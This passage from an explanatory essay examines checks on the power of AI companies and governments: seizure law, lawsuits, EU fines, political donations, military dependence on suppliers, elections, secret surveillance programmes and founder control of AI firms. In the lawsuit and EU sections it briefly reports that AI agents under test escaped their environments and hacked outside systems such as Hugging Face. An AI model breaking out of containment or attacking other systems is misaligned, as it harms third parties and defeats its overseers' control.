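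*Youngstown* does not prevent nationalization if Congress agrees. The federal government ran the railways during the First World War under a law Congress passed in 1916. The decision is also less useful against measures short of seizure. Anthropic cited it against Trump's order that federal agencies stop using Claude, and this was the only claim Judge Lin rejected outright. She found that the company had not shown that the president clearly lacked authority to give the order.

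If the government takes a company, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay "just compensation", which usually means market value. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose, so a government that took only the model weights might also have to pay. The leading AI companies are worth at least hundreds of billions of dollars, and Congress would have to appropriate the money. But compensation normally comes after the taking, which an owner entitled to payment usually cannot stop, and a court might need years to decide what the weights were worth.

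*Youngstown* protects an AI company less than it protected the steel mills. When Truman returned the mills, their owners were roughly where they had been before the seizure. A government that held an AI company for eight weeks could copy the weights and train its own staff to use them. A court could order the company returned, but it could not be sure of undoing the copying and training, so the government might keep the power the model gave it.

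These limits probably make restricting a company more attractive to officials than seizing it. An order that stops sales or blocks a release gives them much of the control they might want, and the government seldom has to pay compensation, because courts rarely treat profits lost to regulation as a taking.

### Lawsuits, fines and market access

Most enforcement against AI companies uses ordinary law and comes after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

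The suit shows that state governments, as well as the federal government, have power over an American company. If federal officials favoured OpenAI, California could still sue it. A lawsuit can make internal documents public and impose large costs, and a judge can order a company to change how it works. But this suit came four months after the attack, and a trial could take years. A lawsuit is therefore mainly useful as a deterrent against a company whose lead might become decisive within months.

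The European Union can act earlier, at least on paper. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in annual sales, that would be €1.5 billion. A company that expected a decisive lead might well accept such a fine, so losing access to a market of about 450 million people is probably the stronger threat.

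Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, which would prevent the Commission from regulating the testing of unreleased models. If they are right, the Commission has the least power over the models a company keeps for itself, which matter most here. The Commission can keep a company out of Europe, but only the US government can stop one from training a model in the United States.

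### Political spending

Companies can help to replace officials by donating to political committees. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a group of committees with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards. American law sets no limit on donations to committees of this kind, as long as the committees do not coordinate their spending with candidates.

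So far the industry has a mixed record in Washington. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a measure, popular with large AI companies, that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. After failing to persuade a large legislature, the companies got part of what they wanted from one man. Their money may not have produced the order, since several of Trump's advisers already opposed state regulation.

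Political spending can also affect which company a government favours. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump committee in 2025, according to federal filings. Hours after the Pentagon announced its break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply it. In a leaked memo that Judge Lin describes, Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. She based her ruling on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon and did not decide whether donations had mattered.

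Political spending works too slowly to protect a company from a sudden order. Its main danger is that it can make the government less willing to act at all. A company that had helped elect the president and many members of Congress would have less reason to fear an order like the one in June, and the government would be a poor check on it. This kind of capture is harder when rival companies have opposing interests, as Anthropic and OpenAI have had over regulation.

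### When an army depends on a supplier

A government that relies on a company's product has a reason to avoid a fight with that company. Before the dispute, the Pentagon's classified systems depended on Claude alone. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael called this dependence a mistake in September 2026. He asked what would have happened if Claude had fallen behind its rivals.

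The Pentagon still depended on Anthropic while punishing it. Trump and Hegseth wanted a six-month phase-out, so the Pentagon called Anthropic a threat to national security while insisting that it keep providing its service. Officials also kept discussing the use of Mythos with the company. By 10 September, a little over six months after Trump's order, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Michael said that military users of Maven, a targeting and intelligence system built by the software company Palantir, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. He was not a neutral judge, but nothing suggests that the change caused a serious loss of capability.

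Anthropic's leverage was therefore real but lasted only months, because the Pentagon could get comparable models from companies that had agreed to its terms. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government to describe close military ties with OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. With four suppliers, the Pentagon could do without one. If a single company were far ahead, the Pentagon would have to accept its terms, use weaker AI or take over the company.

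A company's leverage also depends on how it delivers its product. Anthropic handed over a copy of Claude that it could not switch off, so it could not have withdrawn the model from an operation. It could only refuse to supply newer versions, a threat that grows with time. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks the newest models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, an army left with a year-old model could handle tasks only about a sixth as long as those the newest model could handle.

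### Starlink in Ukraine

A company that runs a service on its own equipment has more immediate power. Starlink, the satellite internet network of Elon Musk's SpaceX, became essential to Ukraine's army soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian units used it to communicate and to guide drones. SpaceX could remotely change where the terminals worked.

In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with naval drones that relied on Starlink. Musk refused a request to turn on coverage there, and later said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, then corrected the account. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had also ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive later in September 2022, and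 that this left some troops without communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

In these cases a private individual overruled a government at war about its own operations. Ukraine could not compel SpaceX, an American company, and no other supplier could quickly replace it. Musk held no public office, and Ukraine could not appeal his decisions to any court or legislature.

Musk had much less freedom with his own government. SpaceX asked the Pentagon in late 2022 to pay for Starlink service in Ukraine, and by June 2023 it had a Pentagon contract to provide it. In June 2025, during a public quarrel in which Trump threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies, Musk said SpaceX would retire Dragon, the only American spacecraft then regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours and Trump did not carry out his, probably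 because SpaceX earned billions of dollars from federal contracts and NASA had no quick replacement for Dragon.

A home government can also use a company's power over foreigners for its own ends. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink while pressing it to sign a minerals agreement. Musk denied this. The June order against Anthropic had a similar effect on foreign users of Fable 5, who lost access because of a decision in Washington they had no say in. A country that depends on American AI is therefore exposed both to the company that supplies it and to the US government, and has few ways to restrain either.

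## Elections, legislatures and courts as checks on a government

A government that can overrule an AI company needs checks on its own power. In a democracy, voters can remove the government's leaders, legislators can investigate them and refuse them funding, and judges can declare their orders unlawful. These checks work only if people find out what the government is doing while they can still stop it.

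### How elections restrain a leader

Economists have modelled elections as a way to control officials who care mainly about themselves. In *The Control of Politicians* (Barro, 1973), an officeholder can profit from office, for example by overpaying contractors who return part of the money. Voters set a limit on this profit and vote out anyone who exceeds it. The officeholder can take as much as possible now and lose the next election, or stay within the limit and win another term. Staying within the limit is worthwhile only if the officeholder gives up less this term than they would lose next term by being voted out.

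Voters therefore can't demand perfect honesty. Suppose an official could take $100,000 a year, would earn the same salary in another job, and discounts future income at 5 percent a year. Under Barro's formula, voters can limit the official to taking about $9,500 a year with two-year terms. With four-year terms, they have to tolerate about $18,000, because the punishment is further away.

A leader in their last term no longer faces the threat of losing re-election, and this seems to affect how American governors behave. All else equal, economic growth is higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs are lower, under governors who can run again than under term-limited ones. Barro suggests that parties can partly replace the threat of losing office by offering later appointments to officials who behave well. The Constitution bars President Trump, who is in his second term, from winning a third,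 so elections now restrain him mainly through what they could do to his party.

Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, added that voters usually can't see what officials do, only results that depend partly on luck. In his model, voters ignore promises, which officials have no reason to keep, and re-elect anyone under whom life has gone well enough. An officeholder gives up on re-election and exploits the office if voters set the standard too high, and does very little if they set it too low. In Ferejohn's simplest example, an officeholder facing the best constant standard meets it only half the time. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a paper of the same title, corrected his solution and found that voters do better with a standard that starts strict and becomes more lenient over time.

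Voters lose control of an officeholder when each considers only their own benefits. The officeholder then needs to satisfy only a bare majority and can replace any supporter who demands a lot with one who will accept less. Voters undercut one another until the officeholder has to give them nothing. They regain control if they judge the officeholder by how the whole country is doing. A leader whose AI produced great wealth would have a lot to distribute, and so a strong reason to keep voters thinking about their own shares.

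### How AGI could weaken elections

Both models come down to a comparison between what a leader gains from abuse and what it puts at risk. A leader holds back when:

(chance of keeping office if well-behaved − chance if abusive) × value of office > gain from abuse

Suppose a well-behaved leader has a 60 percent chance of keeping office. An abusive leader has an 80 percent chance of exposure, and an exposed leader keeps office only 10 percent of the time. If the abuse stays hidden, the chance is still 60 percent. An abusive leader therefore keeps office 20 percent of the time overall. If office is worth 100 units, abuse costs the leader 40 units on average, and a gain of 25 is not worth it. AGI could change every number in this example:

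| Change | Keeps office if well-behaved | Keeps office if abusive | Value of office | Expected loss from abuse | Gain from abuse | Holds back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 100 | 40 | 25 | Yes |
| Abuse gains more | 60% | 20% | 100 | 40 | 60 | No |
| Chance of exposure falls to 30% | 60% | 45% | 100 | 15 | 25 | No |
| Exposed leaders keep office 40% of the time | 60% | 44% | 100 | 16 | 25 | No |
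| Half the time, votes no longer decide who holds office | 80% | 60% | 100 | 20 | 25 | No |
| Office is worth more and abuse gains more | 60% | 20% | 300 | 120 | 60 | Yes |
| The same, and chance of exposure falls to 30% | 60% | 45% | 300 | 45 | 60 | No |

The gain from abusing power could grow because a leader with AGI might be able to win lasting power, while a corrupt official today mostly gets money. Abuse could also become harder to see because fewer people would take part in it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, gave an example on EconTalk (2026). American agencies can already buy data on people's movements and web browsing, but they have lacked the staff to study more than a few important targets. AI could do the work of millions of analysts without anyone having to recruit them.

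There is some evidence that AI can also shape opinion. Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues reported in *Nature* in December 2025 that short conversations with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. But the participants had agreed to talk to an AI, and a campaign would probably find most voters harder to reach.

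Votes could matter less if obedient AI replaced the people a leader needs to enforce an illegal decision, such as cancelling an election. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that even authoritarian leaders must consider public opinion, because their soldiers are members of the public.

AGI would probably make the presidency far more valuable, which could help voters. Barro and Ferejohn both found that voters have more control when office is worth more, because leaders then have more to lose. But a leader's incentive to serve voters is the value of office multiplied by how much serving them well raises the chance of keeping it, so a more valuable office doesn't help if serving them well no longer raises that chance. A leader who values office highly also has more reason to seek a way of keeping it without winning elections.

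### Two secret programmes

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Almost nobody in Congress knew what it was for. The army hid the money in broad budget lines for engineering and production. In 1943 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, persuaded Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was investigating military spending, to leave the project alone. When the project needed more money in 1944, officials briefed three leaders of the House and four senators, who got the funds approved while keeping their purpose from more than 500 other members. Truman did not receive a full briefing until April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

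Americans voted for Congress in 1942 and for a president in 1944 without knowing that the Manhattan Project existed, so they could not approve or reject it at the polls, though they might well have approved of it in wartime. By the next national election, in November 1946, the United States had dropped two atomic bombs and Congress had passed a law on who would control the technology.

A government would find it harder to hide a leading AGI effort today, because the companies are famous and their data centres are enormous. It could much more easily hide how it used a model once it had one. The closest precedent is the National Security Agency's secret collection of Americans' telephone records, which showed who had called whom, when and for how long.

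President George W. Bush began the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in October 2001 on his authority alone. Government lawyers claimed that the Constitution gave him this power, and Justice Department officials threatened to resign when they learned of the wider surveillance programme. In 2006 the government moved the collection under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side. USA Today reported on the collection that year, but the government did not confirm it. In March 2013 a senator asked the director of national intelligence, who was under oath, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and he answered no. According to a guest post on Astral Codex Ten, agencies use "collecting" only for searching a database, and call creating the database "gathering".

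In June 2013 The Guardian published a secret court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued within days. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the law the government relied on had never authorised the programme. A month later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection that November.

The programme ran for almost twelve years before the leak, and for more than thirteen and a half before a court ruled against it. Voters chose a president three times before the leak, and in 2008 they replaced a Republican with a Democrat, who kept the programme going. Voters could not punish a government for something they did not know about, and a new leader had little reason to give up a useful power that nobody was complaining about.

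### Why courts may never hear the case

A plaintiff in a federal court must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. Secrecy makes this very difficult to show. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law on surveillance of foreigners abroad because they thought the government was probably intercepting their calls with clients and sources. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing, because they could not show that the government had intercepted any of their calls or certainly would, and only the government had that information.

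Snowden's leak gave the ACLU standing to sue, because the order he disclosed covered Verizon's business customers and the ACLU was one. Without such a leak, the executive's own view of the law can stand for years. According to a guest post on Astral Codex Ten, courts have refused standing to people who wanted to test the president's claim to inherent surveillance powers, and that claim has become the executive's standard legal position as a result.

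A plaintiff who has standing may still lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if revealing it would endanger national security. The head of the relevant department must formally claim the privilege, and a judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger, sometimes without seeing the evidence. The Supreme Court set out these rules in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after three widows sued over the crash of a military aircraft and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. When the families saw the report about half a century later, it contained evidence of poor maintenance and little about the secret equipment on board.

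Sometimes the state secrets privilege ends the whole case. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA in March 2015 for copying internet traffic from major cables. A judge dismissed the suit for lack of standing, and an appeals court revived it. In 2021 the appeals court agreed that Wikimedia had enough evidence of standing to continue, but ended the case because the NSA could not defend itself without revealing secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in February 2023, so the suit ended after almost eight years without any court deciding whether the surveillance was legal.

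AI could make both obstacles worse. A guest post on Astral Codex Ten describes a possible abuse in which an AI reads a large database of messages and gives each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. A citizen who wanted to challenge the system would first have to prove that it existed and had scored them. An AI company might know more about the system than anyone else outside government, but it would also have trouble suing, because the Supreme Court has refused since the 1870s to hear disputes over contracts that are themselves secret.

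The obstacles are much smaller when the government acts openly. Hegseth publicly announced the supply chain label, so Anthropic could sue within days and easily show what it stood to lose.

### How long each check takes

Some checks are fast enough to matter even if AI progresses quickly. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. The last column of this table shows how much longer those tasks would become in the time each check takes if that rate continued.

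| Check | Example | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency court order | Judge Lin's suspension of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, 2026 | 17 days from the lawsuit | 1.1 times |
| Impeachment | Trump's second, 2021 | 38 days from the attack on the Capitol to his acquittal | 1.2 times |
| Supreme Court ruling on a public order | The steel seizure case, 1952 | 8 weeks from the seizure | 1.3 times |
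| Legislative inquiry | The Church Committee, which investigated spying on Americans, 1975–76 | 15 months to its final report | 9 times |
| Lawsuit over a secret programme, after a leak | The ACLU's telephone records case, 2013–15 | 23 months | 30 times |
| Election of the House | Every two years | Up to 24 months | 34 times |
| Election of a president | Every four years | Up to 48 months | About 1,200 times |

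Nobody knows whether the trend will last for two years, let alone four, and it covers only one skill. The last column shows how different the government's tools could be by the time a check took effect. It does not measure the government's lead, since its rivals would be improving too. A committee investigating a surveillance system might finish its report after the agency had replaced that system several times.

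The fastest checks also have weaknesses. An emergency order requires a plaintiff who knows what has happened. Conviction after impeachment requires two-thirds of the Senate, which has never removed a president. Inquiries can lead to lasting reform, but slowly. The main law that followed the Church Committee created the secret surveillance court, and Congress did not pass it until 1978.

AI could shorten some of these delays by helping investigators and judges work through evidence, but not the wait between elections. After the midterm elections of November 2026, Americans will not choose another Congress or president until November 2028, and that president will take office in January 2029.

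Legislatures can act before any abuse occurs, however. The Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so Congress could require reports on military AI as a condition of each budget, or ban particular uses. This would probably be much more effective than an inquiry afterwards. Members would still need to know enough to set the right conditions, and during the Manhattan Project most did not.

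### The argument from democratic mandate

Even with these weaknesses, many people think that elected officials have a much better claim to control powerful AI than company executives do. The argument became prominent in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will give its holder great power, including military power.
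2. Decisions about how to use such power are political decisions.
3. In a democracy, political decisions belong to people whom voters can choose and remove.
4. A company that restricts the government's use of its AI is making those decisions itself, although nobody elected its executives.

If all four are true, elected officials should decide how the government uses AI, within the law, and companies should not add restrictions of their own.

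The technology analyst Ben Thompson defended this position in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published days after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. He asked what standard could decide which uses of AI to allow, if not laws passed by an elected Congress. He also quoted Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, who thinks even simple restrictions involve political judgement. For example, a company that allows only "defensive" autonomous weapons has to decide whether protecting an aircraft carrier off a hostile coast counts as defence.

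Thompson said that his argument was more brutal and did not depend on democracy. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson wrote that if AI is that powerful, a company that controls it is building a rival to the US military, and the government will either make the company submit or destroy it. The economics writer Noah Smith agreed in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He wrote that if Anthropic alone had an obedient superintelligence, Amodei would in effect be "the Emperor of Earth". He argued that a state has to have a monopoly on force, and that no state of any kind would let a private company own something more powerful than nuclear weapons.

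The argument about force, as Smith presents it, applies to a dictatorship as much as to a democracy. It gives a reason to expect governments to take control, but not to think their control would be less dangerous than a company's. A president with sole command of the same superintelligence would be as hard to resist as Smith's emperor. Only the argument from mandate gives a reason to prefer a government, and that reason depends on voters still being able to remove its leaders.

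Rob Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for more government oversight of AI, criticised Thompson for moving from predicting that the state would crush Anthropic to suggesting that people should accept it. On the talk show TBPN, Thompson said he had meant only to describe what would happen and regretted not making this clear. He wanted Congress to pass a law on AI surveillance, but maintained that if the law doesn't decide which uses are acceptable, someone else must, and that people with power would not tolerate leaving the decision to a private executive.

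### Is refusing to sell a way of ruling?

Most of the replies attack the fourth premise. Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, pointed out that military contracts routinely limit how the buyer can use a product. They may rule out using a communications system in certain countries, for example, or flying a jet in conditions its maker has not tested. He conceded that Anthropic's limits looked more like policy than engineering, and that the military probably should not agree to such terms. But he thought the proper remedy was to cancel the contract, and that threatening to destroy the company was an attack on private property itself. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likewise thought the government was free to turn down Anthropic's terms, but not to ruin a company for refusing to sell.

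Scott Alexander made a related argument in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. He wrote that citizens owe the state obedience to the law, which includes freedom of contract and conscience. If the government wants to force unwilling scientists to help with surveillance, he thought it would be better to try the Defense Production Act than to use the supply chain label. Using the Act would make officials look authoritarian and hurt them politically, which he called the system working as intended. In the accountability model, open compulsion raises the chance that voters find out and punish the leader.

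Wiblin argued that the freedom to refuse the state is part of democracy, and that nobody has it in countries like China and North Korea. He also cited a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use of AI as to support letting the military use it however it wants. A poll is no substitute for an election, especially during a partisan dispute, but this one makes it harder to claim that Anthropic was defying the public.

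These replies depend on the government having other suppliers, as the Pentagon did. The fourth premise would be much stronger if one company were far ahead of its rivals. Alexander accepted that AI's strategic importance might have made the dispute a national security issue if there had been no other AI companies.

### The executive is not the whole of democracy

Under the third premise, political decisions belong to people voters can remove, but the Pentagon spoke only for the executive branch. The writer John Gruber (2026), who read Thompson's essay as a case against rule by corporations, noted that Congress was absent from the dispute. Ball warned against equating democratic control with government control, and thought the gap between them was growing.

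The phrase "all lawful uses" should let Congress set the limits, since it writes the laws, but in practice the executive has a lot of room to decide what those laws mean. Ball told EconTalk that the administration would decide what was lawful until a court stopped it. A guest post on Astral Codex Ten found that no statute deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main rule is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate" human judgement without defining "appropriate", and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time.

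Lawyers and commentators disagree about how much surveillance the law already forbids. Michael Dorf, a legal scholar, argued in *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (Dorf on Law, 2026) that mass surveillance is already unlawful, so a contract limited to lawful purposes arguably excludes it. *AI's mass surveillance problem* (Axios, 2026) argues that few laws limit what the government can do with AI and that some very unpopular uses may be legal. Much of the disagreement is probably about definitions. Ball noted that national security law doesn't generally treat the analysis of purchased data as surveillance, although most people would.

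Thompson and his critics mostly agree that Congress should settle the matter. Ball doubts that it will, and wrote that passing a law is no longer "Plan A" for anyone who wants results soon. If he is right, the choice is often between restrictions that company executives write and discretion that officials keep. Wiblin suggested that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome a supplier's restrictions, because they would also bind a less scrupulous successor.

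### People without a vote

About 96 percent of the world's people live outside the United States and can't vote for the president or Congress. In Barro's and Ferejohn's models, a leader therefore loses nothing by harming them unless American voters object. US law also protects them much less than Americans. It allows mass surveillance of foreigners in their own countries, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution.

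Millions of foreign citizens living in the United States have more legal protection than those abroad, but they cannot vote in federal elections. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also covered them.

Foreigners have no vote over the US government or an American company. Their own governments can bargain with the US government, and a treaty would bind later presidents more firmly than a company's promise binds its next chief executive. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties, however. A foreign citizen who expects no such treaty has much less reason than an American to accept the argument that a democratic mandate makes the government less dangerous.

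## Boards, shareholders and founder control in AI companies

Americans may have to wait four years to replace a president, but a company's board can dismiss its chief executive in a single meeting, without proving wrongdoing. A company's leader is therefore much easier to remove in principle, but the directors have to be willing to act, and at the leading AI companies a handful of founders or trustees choose most of them.

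### How shareholders can remove a chief executive

Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are Delaware corporations. Under Delaware law, shareholders elect directors, usually every year, and the directors appoint the chief executive, whom they can dismiss at any time. Unhappy shareholders can elect new directors, or an outside investor can buy enough shares to replace the board.

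Even a very small shareholder can sometimes win board seats. In 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil's shares, won three of the twelve seats on its board because much larger funds voted for its candidates. Most shareholders never try, because a campaign is expensive and the investor who pays for it gets only a small part of any gain.

Courts enforce directors' duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. But judges seldom second-guess an informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it, and most large companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith, put the company's interests before their own, and try to monitor the company's most serious risks.

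In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The directors had no regular process for overseeing food safety. By the same reasoning, directors of an AI company who never asked whether its agents could escape from test environments might breach their duty. But the shareholder was suing on the company's behalf for the company's losses, so any damages would have gone to Blue Bell, not to the victims' families.

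Directors owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, so the duties mostly don't cover harm to the public. The main exception is that directors may not knowingly make the company break the law, even for profit. A coup would certainly be illegal, but many of the steps towards one might not be. For example, directors would breach no duty by giving a single customer exclusive access to the company's best model if they reasonably believed the deal was good for shareholders.

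Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) gives Anthropic's stated benefit as to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty protects directors who put safety before profit, because shareholders would find it hard to sue them. The public has no right to sue directors who put profit before safety. Only shareholders with at least 2 percent of the stock or, at a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less, can sue to enforce the duty. Judges will accept any balance that informed and disinterested directors could reasonably have struck.

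### How extra votes break the chain

Dual-class shares are a share structure in which some shares carry more votes than others, so that a minority owner can control a company. Suppose a founder owns a fraction f of the equity in shares with v votes each, and all other shares have one vote. The founder's share of the votes is:

vf / (vf + 1 − f)

If a founder owns a fraction f of the equity in shares with v votes each, and all other shares have one vote, the founder has half the votes when vf = 1 − f, so f = 1/(v + 1). At ten votes a share, that is one-eleventh of the equity, or about 9.1 percent. At twenty votes a share, it is about 4.8 percent.

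Three companies that build leading or near-leading models use ten-vote shares:

| Company | Who controls it | Share of votes | Share of equity | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | 13.5% | Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.7% together | About 6%, not counting any non-voting shares | Sundar Pichai |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | About 82% | About 42% | Musk |

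Zuckerberg's holding, reported in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), almost exactly fits the formula, which gives 61 percent of the votes for 13.5 percent of the equity. Eleven of the board's twelve nominees for director in 2026 count as independent, meaning that they have no significant business ties to the company, but they still need Zuckerberg's votes to keep their seats. At the May meeting, shareholders considered a proposal to change to one vote per share, which the board opposed. The proposal could not have passed without him. Based on the turnout Meta (2026) reported, it would have received 34 percent of the votes if every ordinary share represented at the meeting had supported it.

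Alphabet is different because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a founder and has less than 1 percent of the votes. According to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the founder Larry Page has 27.4 percent and his co-founder Sergey Brin has 25.3 percent. Together they have enough votes to replace the board, which could then replace Pichai, so they are a real check on him. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders could decide between them.

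Other Alphabet shareholders would like every share to carry one vote. A proposal to do this got 31.1 percent of the vote in June 2026. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that it would have got 95.9 percent without the ten-vote shares. Alphabet does not publish results by type of share, so the estimate assumes that all the ten-vote shares voted with the board.

The same analysis gives a reason to doubt that equal votes would make AI much safer, because the shareholders who would gain most from them showed little interest in using them to supervise AI. Without the ten-vote shares, a proposal to make the audit committee responsible for overseeing AI would have got only about 11.5 percent. A request for a report on the data used to train AI would have got 37.6 percent, the most of any AI proposal on the ballot. Some shareholders may have thought these measures unnecessary, since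 Alphabet had set up a risk committee the previous October.

Musk's control of SpaceX is the most complete of the three. SpaceX bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. SpaceX said in its *S-1/A* filing that he would hold about 82 percent of the votes after the sale. Holders of the shares that carry ten votes each elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up, which is five of eight. Only those shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Fortune (2026) reported on a letter in which investors pointed out that he could be removed only if he voted against himself.

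### What a lawsuit can still do

When a founder has most of the votes, the main thing other shareholders can still do is sue. They are most likely to win when the founder has a conflict of interest, for example because the company is buying something the founder owns. Musk, for instance, controlled both companies when SpaceX bought xAI.

In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to win lawsuits over deals with a controlling shareholder. Judges had usually examined whether such a deal was fair unless both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the other shareholders had approved it. Now either approval is generally enough, except when the controlling shareholder is buying out everyone else. The law also largely limits the records shareholders can inspect before suing to formal ones, such as minutes and board papers, so they usually couldn't see emails between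 a founder and the engineers. Supporters argued that the courts had become unpredictable and that companies were leaving for other states.

The law also narrows the definition of a controlling shareholder, generally excluding anyone with less than a third of the votes, even if they run the company. Page and Brin each hold less than a third, so the stricter rules would apply to their dealings with Alphabet only if a court found that they had agreed to act together.

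Musk moved SpaceX's legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down his pay package at Tesla. Under the bylaws described in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), shareholders need 3 percent of the company's shares to sue on its behalf. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $30 billion of stock. Shareholders also give up jury trials and cannot bring class actions without the company's agreement. An ordinary investor who thought Musk was misusing xAI's models would have almost no way to get the matter before a judge.

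### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that people without a financial interest in the company would eventually choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust owns a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove directors. It could at first elect one of five directors, and this was to rise to two and then three. The trustees choose their own successors.

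When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, it added a second special class of shares, Class F. Founder LLC will own the only Class F share, according to Wise's *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026). The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei and six other co-founders, but not Ben Mann, whom Anthropic also considers a co-founder, according to Dina's *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026).

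Anthropic's Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on almost everything except the trust's directors. Its number of votes adjusts to keep that percentage, so if all other shareholders had 1 billion votes between them, it would have about 1.004 billion. A founder at Meta or SpaceX, by contrast, has a fixed number of votes per share and loses control by selling too many shares. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an arrangement that lets them do so without losing any control. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days.

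The trust and the founders can each block the other on some matters. The trust elects a majority of the directors, who could dismiss Amodei, and the founders cannot use the Class F share to vote those directors out. A sale of the company would need approval from the board and then the shareholders, so either the trust's directors or the founders could stop it. Ordinary investors could not dismiss Amodei or stop a sale.

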